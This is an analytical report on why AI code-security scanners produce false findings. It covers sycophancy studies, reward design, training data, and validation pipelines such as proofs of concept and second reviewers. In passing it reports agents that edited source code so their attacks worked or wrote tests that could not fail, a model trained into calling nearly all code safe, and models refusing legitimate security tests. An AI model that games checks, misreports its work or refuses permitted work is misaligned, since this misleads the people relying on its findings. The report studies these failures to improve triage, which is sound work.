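The claim that AI tools over-report because of their design comes from a news report about Cloudflare's post. CyberScoop's *AI might cut false positives, but it won’t stop the slop* describes the tools as "designed to give the user what they're asking for", even when it isn't there. The next paragraph quotes Bourzikas as saying that the bias is reasonable for exploring code but ruinous for triage. A reader could easily conclude that Cloudflare had blamed the tools' design, but in the original post Bourzikas was discussing the large number of hedged findings.

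### From ratings to lists of flaws

Training for helpfulness can cause over-reporting only if three conditions hold. The people or models that rate answers must prefer answers that seem useful, even wrong ones. They must also rate a list of flaws as more useful than a report that there are none. Training must then make such lists more likely in general, including for code that has no flaws.

There is good evidence that training on user ratings can make a model more sycophantic. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar et al., 2025) recounts how OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, saying it had weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. So preference training can increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on which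 preferences developers reward.

Users may not notice when sycophancy makes a chatbot's answers worse. Bo and colleagues asked 24 undergraduates to debug two small machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors, using a different chatbot for each program. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1, but one had instructions to endorse the student's misconceptions. With that chatbot, students corrected fewer of their misconceptions and relied more often on bad advice. Yet they rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they had noticed no difference.

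These students' ratings would have neither penalised nor favoured the sycophantic chatbot. The study is small, and the sycophancy came from an instruction rather than training, so the study shows only how people might fail to notice the problem.

Model judges can also accept a plausible but wrong finding. Li, Yu and Wang (2026), in *From SFT to RL*, had three models judge 400 analyses of vulnerable code and checked their judgments by hand. The judges received a description of the real flaw, so they only had to decide whether each analysis matched it. GPT-4.1 mini still accepted 59 wrong analyses, mostly ones that named a similar type of flaw but explained it incorrectly. Of the two open models, GPT-OSS-20B made five mistakes and GPT-OSS-120B made one. A good judge that has a description of the real flaw can therefore avoid most of these errors, but someone comparing two answers in a chat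 window usually doesn't have one.

The idea that raters prefer a list of flaws to a report that finds none has much less support. Neither Cloudflare nor CyberScoop offers evidence for it. A beginner who cannot check the list might prefer it, but an experienced reviewer would mark down invented flaws, and a developer who wants to release the code may prefer to hear that it is fine.

Companies also train their models to refuse some requests, and models don't always do what security teams ask, whether or not that training is the reason. Dahiya and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 refused legitimate security tests in two or three out of five runs. Mythos Preview also refused some of Cloudflare's requests, although it lacked the extra safeguards of publicly available models. It declined to look for vulnerabilities in one project, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's environment.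 In another project, it found and confirmed several serious memory bugs but refused to write a demonstration exploit.

### False reassurance

If models fit their answers to what the user wants, they should also under-report vulnerabilities when a developer says "I think this is safe."

Some older and smaller models do tend to agree with what they are told. GPT-3.5 withdrew almost all of its correct "vulnerable" verdicts when Yin disputed them, and two small open models overlooked most code smells when Fahad and colleagues told them the code was clean. But other results do not fit a simple tendency to agree. Shahriar and colleagues did not test sycophancy, but in their experiment GPT 5.2 flagged less of the vulnerable code when the prompt said that an earlier analysis had marked it vulnerable.

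*Calibration Without Comprehension* asked models whether a piece of Linux kernel code was vulnerable, then asked again with a hint naming the flaw to check for, such as the use of memory after the program has released it. The hint reveals what the user suspects, so a model that leans toward agreement should flag more code when given it. The table shows the results on flaws from before 2025 for three models that almost always gave a verdict.

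| Model | Vulnerable code flagged, no hint | With hint | Repaired code flagged, no hint | With hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 76% | 92% | 79% | 89% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 84% | 61% | 83% | 57% |
| Mistral | 88% | 20% | 90% | 26% |

Only CodeLlama flagged more code when it received a hint. Mistral missed 80% of the flaws it had been told to look for. Part of the drop in flagged code may be reasonable, because a model that suspected some other flaw should answer "no" to the narrower question. Even so, the results are hard to explain if false findings come mainly from models confirming whatever the user suspects.

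### When guessing pays

A test or training reward can encourage false findings even if it doesn't depend on anyone's approval. Many tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure can expect 0.3 points from answering and none from declining, so guessing always raises its expected score. *Calibration Without Comprehension* scores models this way, so Qwen3-4B, which declined most questions before fine-tuning, did far worse than a coin toss. A company that selects its models by such scores will get models that rarely admit uncertainty.

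This scoring rewards giving a verdict, but not "vulnerable" in particular. The bias toward reporting flaws appears when a test counts the known flaws in a list and ignores everything else on it, because an extra guess can then only help. Suppose that a real finding earns *a* points, a false one costs *b* points, and leaving a finding out earns nothing. Reporting a suspected flaw pays if the probability *p* that it is real satisfies

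p > b / (a + b).

The model should report everything it can think of if there is no penalty for false findings, but only findings that are more likely than not to be real if the penalty for a false finding equals the reward for a real one.

Li and colleagues found that a reward can also make a model under-report. They trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers to each question and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. In one version, where an answer earned 1 point for naming the right type of flaw, or a close relative in the CWE catalogue, and lost 1 point otherwise, the model learned to call nearly everything safe.

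The arithmetic makes this unsurprising. Let *p* be the probability that the code is vulnerable and *q* the probability that the model names the type correctly if it is. Calling the code safe earns 1 − 2p points on average. Flagging it earns 2pq − 1, if every flag on safe code counts as wrong. Flagging is therefore better only when

p > 1 / (1 + q).

A model that names the right vulnerability type a quarter of the time should flag code only if it estimates more than an 80% chance that the code is vulnerable. Half of the training samples were repaired code, and the model could barely distinguish them from the vulnerable half, so its estimate would rarely be that high.

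Rewarding only the correct label, "vulnerable" or "safe", also failed, leaving the model worse than it was before reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues attribute this to rewarding lucky guesses. In a sample of 400 answers from the original Qwen3-4B, 138 correctly called vulnerable code vulnerable, but by their percentages only about 15 of those identified the actual flaw. A reward based on labels would have reinforced the wrong explanation in the rest. A model trained this way could learn to write convincing accounts of flaws that don't exist, even if no person had ever rated such an account favorably.

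### What the other explanations predict

Several other causes could produce the same false findings, and more than one may be at work.

| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Training to please users | Tuning adds false findings when the user asks for flaws, and false reassurance when the user expects safe code |
| Security texts that mostly describe real flaws | The model over-reports before it has any chat training, and examples of harmless code reduce the problem |
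| Other biases from pretraining | Models with the same pretraining lean the same way, whatever their later training |
| Requests that presuppose a flaw | A neutral question removes most of the false findings |
| Missing context | Information about callers and deployment removes false findings, and its absence also causes missed flaws |
| Misread code | False findings remain even with a neutral question and full context |
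| A preference for false alarms over missed flaws | Many findings are openly uncertain, and there are fewer when false alarms cost more |

(*Pretraining* is the training that comes before instruction tuning.)

### Training data

Dahiya and colleagues attribute over-reporting to what security texts contain. People publish the attack that worked, but rarely the attempts that failed or the suspicious code that turned out to be harmless. Confidentiality agreements and disclosure rules keep much of the rest private. A model trained on these texts learns from many examples in which someone examines code closely and finds a vulnerability.

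Training for helpfulness could plausibly cause over-reporting, but the Defense-LLM paper did not test this. In its test set, 52% of the samples were vulnerable. Defense-LLM flagged 49% of all samples, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash flagged 69%. However, Defense-LLM had both new training data and training to answer "safe" when uncertain, so either change could explain its lower rate. Codex 5.3 flagged 50%, although it is not a specialised security model from the company that built Defense-LLM. Neither public security texts nor training as an assistant seems to make over-reporting inevitable.

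Li and colleagues provide more direct evidence that training data can lead to invented findings. They had a more advanced model, DeepSeek-R1, write sample analyses for Qwen3-4B to imitate. In one version, they gave DeepSeek-R1 the official description of the flaw and its repair before it wrote. Qwen3-4B then learned to cite CVE numbers and types of flaw unrelated to the code, presumably because the sample analyses contained facts that nobody could infer from the code. In the other version, DeepSeek-R1 had to find the flaw unaided, and a judge discarded its wrong answers. After training on those analyses, the model judged about three times as many patched pairs correctly.

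### Biases from pretraining

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tested whether pretraining or instruction tuning has more influence on a model's biases. The researchers measured 32 biases known from human psychology, including the framing and anchoring effects that Shahriar and colleagues later looked for in code reviews. To measure anchoring, they asked a model how much of a budget to allocate, either directly or after asking whether the model intended to allocate more than 74%. The difference between the two answers gave the bias score.

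In one study, researchers tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on two sets of instruction data, one originally used for each model. They tuned each model on each set three times, with different random settings. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models tuned on the same instructions, which suggests that the biases came more from pretraining. On a measure where 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means no grouping, sorting by pretraining scored 0.10 and sorting by instruction data scored 0.03. The pattern also appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had tuned.

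The groups were not very distinct, but tuning still had large effects. One of the biases is a tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. T5's score for this bias rose from −0.03 before tuning to 0.50 afterwards, while OLMo's fell from 0.04 to −0.32. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instruction data, most OLMo models still scored negative and most T5 models still scored positive. Tuning therefore brought out a bias that had barely shown before, and pretraining largely determined its direction.

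If over-reporting works the same way, the helpfulness explanation could be partly right. A model might learn a bias toward "vulnerable" in early training and show it strongly only after it learns to answer requests. But this is a guess, because the experiment involved no code and no preference training.

*Calibration Without Comprehension* found that DeepSeek-R1 leaned toward answering "vulnerable" and GPT-4.1-mini toward "safe", which fits this account but doesn't prove it. Both leanings persisted on flaws published after the models' training data ended. Both models can follow instructions, so learning to do so evidently doesn't push every model toward reporting flaws. The paper attributes the leanings to the underlying pretrained models, but it didn't test either model before its chat training.

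### Prompts, context and misread code

The wording of the request accounts for some false findings, but not most. In the experiment by Shahriar and colleagues, models flagged nearly two thirds of the repaired functions even when the request did not suggest anything was wrong.

Li and colleagues point out that missing context can lead to missed flaws as well as false findings. Missing context therefore explains individual false findings better than it explains a general tendency to label code vulnerable.

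Models also misread code they can see. In *To Err is Machine*, Steenhoek, Rahman and colleagues (2024) read 300 answers in which 14 models had called a function vulnerable. Of the 159 answers that discussed a bounds check or a null check, 80 got the check wrong. StarChat, for example, reported that a function used a pointer without checking it, although the check was three lines earlier. Only eight errors in the 300 answers were unjustified assumptions.

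One GPT-4 warning that Steenhoek and colleagues call a false alarm seems to have been right. GPT-4 flagged a size calculation as possibly exceeding the limit of a 32-bit number, which is about 4.3 billion. Steenhoek and colleagues reject the warning because earlier checks restrict the values, but the largest result those checks allow is 32,767 × 32,767 × 8, or about 8.6 billion.

A model that overlooks a safety check will report a flaw even if the request is neutral and the model has no tendency to please. But such a tendency could also cause the misreading, because a model that expects to find a flaw might look less carefully for the check. Steenhoek and colleagues read only "vulnerable" verdicts, so they can't say whether the models misread code as often when they called it safe.

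A follow-up experiment used an ordinary analysis program to mark the relevant checks and pointer operations. With these marks, three models misread 15% to 70% fewer checks, but they still missed 23% to 67% of the checks and became little better at deciding whether the code was vulnerable.

### A reasonable preference for false alarms

Over-reporting may also be what the user needs. If a missed flaw is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, it makes sense to report anything with more than a 10% chance of being real, and most findings near that threshold will be false. Cloudflare deliberately set up its scanning system to over-report so that it misses less, which Bourzikas writes brings "a lot more noise". Some of the false findings behind the claim about models therefore come from Cloudflare's choice.

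The hedged language that Bourzikas complains about also fits this explanation. Using "possibly" in a finding is an accurate way to report weak evidence, and is a problem only when the reader wanted firm conclusions. Dahiya and colleagues suggest the hedging has another cause, the cautious style that companies train into consumer products. But neither explanation fits the wholly invented reports that curl received.

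### Before and after tuning

The most direct test would compare the same model before and after training for helpfulness, on the same vulnerable and safe code. Steenhoek and colleagues ran a similar test in 2024, using 386 functions and their repaired versions. They compared the base versions of three code models, DeepSeek Coder, StarCoder2 and Code Llama, with instruction-tuned counterparts such as WizardCoder and StarChat2, and found no substantial difference.

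However, the comparison used balanced accuracy, which is 50% whether a model flags 20% of both vulnerable and repaired functions or 80% of both. Tuning could therefore have quadrupled the number of false findings without changing the score. The comparison is good evidence that instruction tuning did not help these models tell vulnerable code from repaired code, but it can't show whether tuning made them report more flaws. In some pairs, different teams made the base and tuned models, so the two models may also differ in other ways.

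An earlier comparison offers some evidence against over-reporting. *How Far Have We Gone in Vulnerability Detection Using Large Language Models* (2023) tested models on puzzles from hacking contests and on code from real programs. On the puzzles, versions of Llama 2 trained on human feedback did worse than models of the same size trained only on sample answers. The paper suggests that too much training on human feedback had damaged their abilities. On the real programs, the usual error was to report no vulnerability when there was one. Models trained on human feedback also strongly favoured certain types of flaw. But the models compared also differed in their training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback.

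Li and colleagues did follow one model, Qwen3-4B, through several kinds of training. The model could already follow instructions, and it first learned to imitate good security analyses. In one branch, it then received preference training on pairs of its own answers, one accepted and one rejected by a judge. In another, a slightly less trained copy went through reinforcement learning that rewarded it for identifying, locating and correctly explaining the flaw. The test had 985 pairs of vulnerable and repaired code, with some of the surrounding code included. The rates below come from the published results for pairs, and d′ again measures how well the model tells the two versions apart.

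| Version of Qwen3-4B | Flaw found in vulnerable code | Same flaw reported in repaired code | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.6% | 4.9% | 0.3 |
| After imitation | 17.3% | 5.4% | 0.7 |
| After imitation and preference training | 19.8% | 7.0% | 0.6 |
| After imitation and reinforcement learning | 26.0% | 10.0% | 0.6 |

Imitation training made the model better at telling the flawed and repaired versions apart. Preference training and reinforcement learning mainly seem to have made it more likely to report the flaw, whether or not the developers had repaired it. The change from preference training is small and could partly be chance. The values in the last column also depend on the usual assumption that the evidence is equally spread in both groups, which is least certain at such low rates.

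The judge in this experiment rewarded correct analysis, not answers that a user would like. If a chat model reported more false flaws after preference training, that alone would not show it had learned to please people, because rewarding a model for finding real flaws can have the same effect. The table also understates false findings, because the researchers counted an answer as correct if it reported a flaw in repaired code other than the repaired one. They couldn't be sure that the code had no other flaws.

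None of these comparisons isolates training for helpfulness, so the claim that it causes over-reporting remains untested. Isolating it is difficult because outsiders can rarely obtain the early versions of commercial models, and because a pretrained model continues text instead of answering questions. Showing the pretrained model a few solved examples can get around the second problem, but may influence its verdicts. The later stages of training also teach many things at once, including format, caution and knowledge of code.

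OLMo avoids the first obstacle because its makers have published the model and its training data. A convincing test would report the shares of vulnerable and safe code that the pretrained and tuned versions each flag, and would vary what the user appears to expect. The helpfulness explanation would gain support if tuning increased both false findings when the user asked for flaws and false reassurance when the user expected safe code. If the pretrained version already flagged as much safe code as the tuned one, the cause would more likely be the pretraining data.

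## Do proofs and second reviews remove the false findings?

A team can try to remove false findings, whatever their cause, before a developer reads them. Organisations that scan a lot of code have published four kinds of check. The model may have to demonstrate the flaw with a proof of concept. A second model may try to refute the finding. A further step may test whether an attacker's input can reach the flaw when the software runs. A person may then read what is left. Each check catches different errors but can also discard a real flaw.

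| Check | False findings it removes | What can still get through | Real flaws it can discard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of concept | Flaws that do not exist | Ordinary bugs, and attacks that need access the attacker would not have | Flaws that are hard to trigger or cause no visible failure |
| Second model | Misread code and faulty arguments | Mistakes that both models make | Flaws that look like mere departures from good practice |
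| Reachability test | Real bugs that no attacker can trigger | Behaviour that the owners intended | Flaws reached through code or settings that the test does not cover |
| Human review | Findings outside the threat model, exaggerated severity | Convincing errors that a hurried reader accepts | Flaws that nobody has time to examine |

### What a proof of concept proves

A working proof does not always show a real vulnerability. Cloudflare found that an agent would sometimes edit the source code so that its attack worked, then report the bug it had created. Other agents wrote tests that could not fail, such as one that only showed that a function for running commands runs commands. In other cases the attack worked, but only under a threat model that made no sense.

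Cloudflare now requires each proof to run against the unedited code. An ordinary program checks that the files named in the finding exist. Before filing a finding, the agent must also state who the attacker is and which boundary the attack crosses. This last requirement removes findings such as "a user with permission to write to a database can write to it."

Each finding must also come with a proposed repair, and the system runs the same test before and after applying it. If the test fails on the original code and passes on the repaired code, the repaired lines probably caused the problem. But an ordinary bug would pass this check as easily as a vulnerability, and most of the findings in Anthropic's November batch for curl were ordinary bugs.

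A missing proof is harder to interpret because agents often lack something they need for a test, such as a particular operating system or the settings used in production. Cloudflare's rule is to treat a finding without a working proof as fake, although it sets some plausible findings aside for a person to reproduce. It also lets agents request what they lack, and they had made 25,472 requests across 128 projects by June 2026. Once a person supplies the missing item, the system runs the task again. Without that second attempt, a scanner could discard a real flaw only because the agent lacked the means to test it.

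A strict rule requiring an exploit would also have discarded the serious memory bugs for which Mythos Preview refused to write one.

A gentler rule is to give unproven reports lower priority. CNCF, a foundation that hosts open-source projects for cloud computing, takes this approach in *The AI driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026). It warns people not to expect prompt action on a report without a proof, and asks them to have a person review the finding, the proof and any proposed repair before sending them.

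Newer models are better at producing proofs. When Cloudflare tested Mythos Preview, the model wrote code to trigger a suspected bug, ran it, and revised its theory if nothing happened. Other models found many of the same bugs but often stopped after describing them. Mythos Preview's findings contained fewer hedges such as "possibly", and engineers could decide with less work whether to fix or dismiss them.

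That is a company's impression, without counts, and it does not show that the model's initial findings were more accurate. If a model tests its findings before reporting them, the report needs fewer caveats, even if just as many of the initial findings were wrong.

### Cloudflare's counts

Cloudflare's system has two stages, which run on different models. The first searches for flaws and tries to disprove each one. The second merges duplicates, then searches configuration files, internal documents and other records to judge whether an attacker could reach each flaw in production. The table gives the totals up to June 2026.

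| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| Raw candidates | 20,799 |
| Left after validation | 12,057 |
| Total after adding findings from another scanner | 13,841 |
| Duplicates removed | 5,442 |
| Misdirected or low-risk findings removed | 1,154 |
| Sent to engineering teams | 7,245 |

Validation removed 8,742 candidates (42%), but not all of them were false. Besides findings that the validator disproved, they include duplicates, plausible findings that needed manual reproduction, and bugs that Cloudflare handled elsewhere. The 5,442 later duplicates can also be accurate, and the 1,154 include real weaknesses that posed little risk or that the system had attributed to the wrong project. The table therefore shows how much reading the system saved, but not what share of the candidates was false.

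Cloudflare puts the overall reduction at about 65%, from 20,799 to 7,245. But the 7,245 includes flaws from the other scanner, which added 1,784 findings to the pool. If all 1,784 had reached the engineers, only 5,461 of the original candidates would have, a reduction of 74%. The true figure is between 65% and 74%.

Cloudflare also chose to make its finders over-report, which increased the number of raw candidates. Stricter finders would have produced fewer candidates, and a larger share of them would probably have survived.

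Models did most of the judging, so the 7,245 findings are ones that models classified as worth acting on, and some may still be wrong. People supply missing tools, reproduce some findings and review every repair before it goes into the product. In Cloudflare's earlier tests, a few repairs written by a model fixed the original bug but quietly broke something else.

The share of candidates that the validator rejected fell from 40% to 11% over time. Cloudflare attributes this to better information about each project at the start of the search. That is plausible, but the rejection rate would also fall if the validator had become too lenient. The company could distinguish between these explanations by having people check a random sample of accepted and rejected findings.

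Such a sample would also show how many real flaws the validator discards, but not how many the finders miss, a figure Cloudflare does not claim to have.

### Why the second reviewer should be different

Cloudflare reported that having a second agent try to disprove a finding reduced noise far more than telling one agent to be careful. The second agent had different instructions, ran on a different model and could not file findings of its own. Models also gave better answers when asked separately whether the code was faulty and whether an attacker could reach the fault.

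In the earlier example of a program with 100,000 functions, a scan returned 50 real findings and 999 false ones. Suppose a reviewing model dismisses 90% of the false findings and 10% of the real ones. That leaves 45 real findings and about 100 false ones, so precision rises from 5% to 31%.

If a second reviewer has the same error rates as the first but makes independent mistakes, about 40 real findings and 10 false ones remain after both reviews, and precision reaches 80%. If it makes exactly the same mistakes, the second review changes nothing. Two different models probably fall between these cases, since all the models that Dahiya and colleagues tested flagged some of the same safe functions. Two independent reviews also lose more of the real flaws, 19% instead of the 10% lost in a single review.

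### Filtering the alerts of static analysers

Several groups have measured both kinds of error by giving models alerts from rule-based analysers and comparing the models' answers with the known correct ones.

*ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on alerts from the analyser CodeQL. Each model received the code, the path the data takes through the program, and a short guide to the type of flaw. One test used 58 alerts, 35 of them false, from seven open-source Java projects. GPT-5 removed 32 of the false alerts without dismissing any of the 23 real ones. A smaller OpenAI model, GPT-oss-20B, removed 33 but also dismissed five real flaws. Gemini 2.5 Pro dismissed no real flaws but removed only eight false alerts, although it had been one of the best models on artificial programs.

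(These counts follow from the published percentages. In *ZeroFalse* a "positive" is a false alert, so a precision of 100% means that the model dismissed no real flaws.)

The extra information accounts for much of GPT-5's success. With only a brief prompt and the nearby code, its F1 was 62%, compared with 96% for the full version. But the test is small, so although GPT-5 dismissed none of the 23 real flaws, its true rate of wrongly dismissing them could plausibly be up to about 12%. Two projects supplied 29 of the 35 false alerts and none of the real ones, so GPT-5 may have had to recognise only a few distinct situations.

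A larger test found that model review can remove most false alarms, but with a serious drawback. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) used 2,740 small Java programs that OWASP, a non-profit software security group, publishes for testing scanners. Four static analysers together flagged 98% of the safe programs. Three models then reviewed the alerts, either in a single answer or inside one of three agent systems. The best combination was Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent, a system designed for repairing software. It left 6% of the safe programs flagged, compared with 23% when the same model gave a single answer.

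However, when this combination reviewed the vulnerable programs, it dismissed 314 of 1,411 real flaws, or 22%. The errors were very unevenly spread.

| Type of flaw | Real flaws dismissed |
|---|---|
| Running an attacker's script in another user's browser | 0.4% |
| SQL injection | 1.1% |
| Command injection | 2.4% |
| Insecure cookie settings | 50% |
| Weak encryption | 77% |
| Mixing trusted and untrusted data | 77% |
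| Weak hashing (outdated ways of computing a fingerprint of data) | 85% |

The last four types account for 289 of the 314 dismissed flaws. The agent dismissed only about 2% of flaws of other types. The 22% average therefore depends heavily on which flaws the benchmark contains, and a team could reasonably trust this filter with injection alerts but not with encryption alerts.

A model can check for an injection flaw by tracing a visitor's text to the command. Weak hashing has no such path to trace, so the model must judge whether the method is strong enough for its purpose. Xiong and Zhang report that the agent sometimes dismissed weak hashing alerts as advice on good practice or assumed protections that did not exist. False alerts about encryption and cookies were also among the hardest to remove, so the agents had trouble both recognizing real flaws of these types and removing false alerts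 about them.

Suppose an analyser produces 1,000 alerts, 100 of them real, and the filter performs as it did on the benchmark. Developers would receive 136 alerts, 78 of them real, and precision would rise from 10% to 57%. The other 22 real flaws would be among the 864 dismissed alerts. Recovering them would mean reading about 39 dismissed alerts for each real flaw, which would undo most of the reduction in reading that the filter provided.

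### Results on real projects

The benchmark programs are artificial, so Xiong and Zhang also tested 50 CodeQL alerts from real Java projects. One researcher with six years of experience labelled nearly all of them by hand, which took about 20 hours. The next table gives some of the results, calculated from the published percentages. (Some totals are lower, apparently because not every run produced a verdict.)

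| Model and system | False alerts dismissed | Real alerts dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 in OpenHands, a coding agent | 28 of 30 | 12 of 18 |
| GPT-5 in SWE-agent | 25 of 28 | 9 of 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 in OpenHands | 21 of 31 | 2 of 19 |
| DeepSeek Chat in OpenHands | 12 of 31 | 0 of 19 |
| DeepSeek Chat, single answer | 21 of 31 | 11 of 19 |

The paper's abstract highlights the first row, where the filter identified 93% of the false alerts but also dismissed two thirds of the real ones. Claude Sonnet 4 removed fewer false alerts but was much better at distinguishing them from real ones.

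GPT-5's results are hard to reconcile with those in *ZeroFalse*, where it dismissed no real flaws. The two studies defined a real flaw differently, which may explain part of the gap. *ZeroFalse* labelled alerts by comparing them with the fix for a published vulnerability. In the later study, only two of the 50 alerts matched such a fix, and the researcher counted the others as real if they accurately described the code. GPT-5 may have dismissed some accurate alerts as unexploitable, and a security team might agree. The instructions and projects also differed, so the two studies cannot show which difference mattered most.

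The agents did better on 50 alerts from five C and C++ projects. Xiong and Zhang took the code from early 2026, long after Claude Sonnet 4's training data ended. In SWE-agent, the model dismissed 21 of 22 false alerts and only one of 28 real ones. Answering in one step, it dismissed eight of the false alerts. It did no better in one step when given the same files the agent had opened, so the agent's advantage came from investigating in several steps, not from having more text. Some alerts concerned matters such as unused variables, so the test partly measured how accurately the model read code rather than how well it judged attacks.

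An agent can also stray from the alert it is supposed to check. DeepSeek Chat correctly cleared 145 of the safe benchmark programs when it answered in one step, but called them vulnerable when it worked inside SWE-agent. In many of these cases it reported other problems, such as error messages that reveal internal details. Cloudflare's rule that a validator cannot file its own findings is a sensible guard against this.

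Another approach is to dismiss only the alerts that a model rates as most clearly false. In *Towards Effective Complementary Security Analysis using Large Language Models*, Wagner, Müller and colleagues (2025) had models rate their agreement with each alert from 0 to 10, and dismissed only those with the lowest scores. Among the filters that lost no real flaws on the OWASP programs, the best removed about 62% of the false alerts. On 114 findings from a real project, the best model removed 22 of the 65 false ones and kept all 49 real ones.

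These models were older, including GPT-4o, and when researchers pick the best of many models, a perfect record is partly luck. Still, a filter that removes a third of the false alerts and almost none of the real flaws may be more useful to a bank than one that removes nine tenths of the false alerts and a fifth of the real flaws.

### People at the end of the pipeline

GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, put much more human work into a pilot in November 2026. Wolf and Cochran (2026) report in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* that the pilot reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. The pilot, Codename MDASH, takes its name from a Microsoft system that uses teams of agents to find flaws and test whether attackers could exploit them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Microsoft brings AI vulnerability-hunting tool to government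 cloud*).

*開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report from 商傳媒, describes how a Microsoft model scanned six projects: AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. GitHub's security lab removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed the remaining problems by hand and worked out a repair for each, spending about two days per project.

By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported flaws and released 14 of those fixes to users. A maintainer of ImageMagick, which edits and converts pictures, said that it used to take 30 minutes to an hour to understand a security report before starting on a repair, and that reports with a checked suggestion made this much faster. A maintainer of Netty, a library for network programs, said that the bottleneck had moved from finding vulnerabilities to fixing them, which depended on how much time the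 maintainers had.

The researchers cannot have studied every raw finding closely. At 23 minutes each, the pace in the comparison of eleven scanners, 2,000 findings would take about 770 hours, and seven people working full time for 12 days have only about 670. Automatic steps must therefore have removed many findings first, and there is no way to tell from the 99 reports how many of those were real flaws.

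Maintainers responded much better to these reports than to those in Anthropic's public ledger, where only about 4% of reported flaws were marked as fixed in November. Suggested repairs probably helped. But the six projects had received support from a GitHub fund for open-source security and got an average of only 16 or 17 reports each, so they may also have had more time for each one. The 44 flaws without a repair were not necessarily false. Microsoft also announced a new security model at the same time, so it had a product to promote.

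Human review is slow even for a large company. Five months into Anthropic's Glasswing programme, only 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer, according to VulnCheck. Anthropic says independent human review is the limiting step.

Because review is slow, companies usually check only some of their findings, and their published accuracy figures cover only those. For example, Anthropic's 90.6% accuracy figure for Mythos Preview covers 1,752 findings rated high or critical, out of an estimated 23,019 vulnerabilities. It cannot be applied to the thousands with lower ratings.

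A smaller example shows how much a false positive rate can depend on which findings are checked. *Xint's False Positive Rate* (Leano, 2026) explains how the security vendor Xint arrives at a rate below 25%. Its scan of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, flagged 411 possible vulnerabilities and rated 17 of them critical. A researcher tried to build a proof of concept for each of those 17 and succeeded with 14, so the company reports a false positive rate of 18%, which covers only the critical findings.

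Leano acknowledges that false positives may not be evenly spread across severity levels. The three failures may also include real flaws that were hard to trigger. For the whole scan, the share of false findings could be anywhere from less than 1% (if the other 394 findings are all real) to 97% (if none are).
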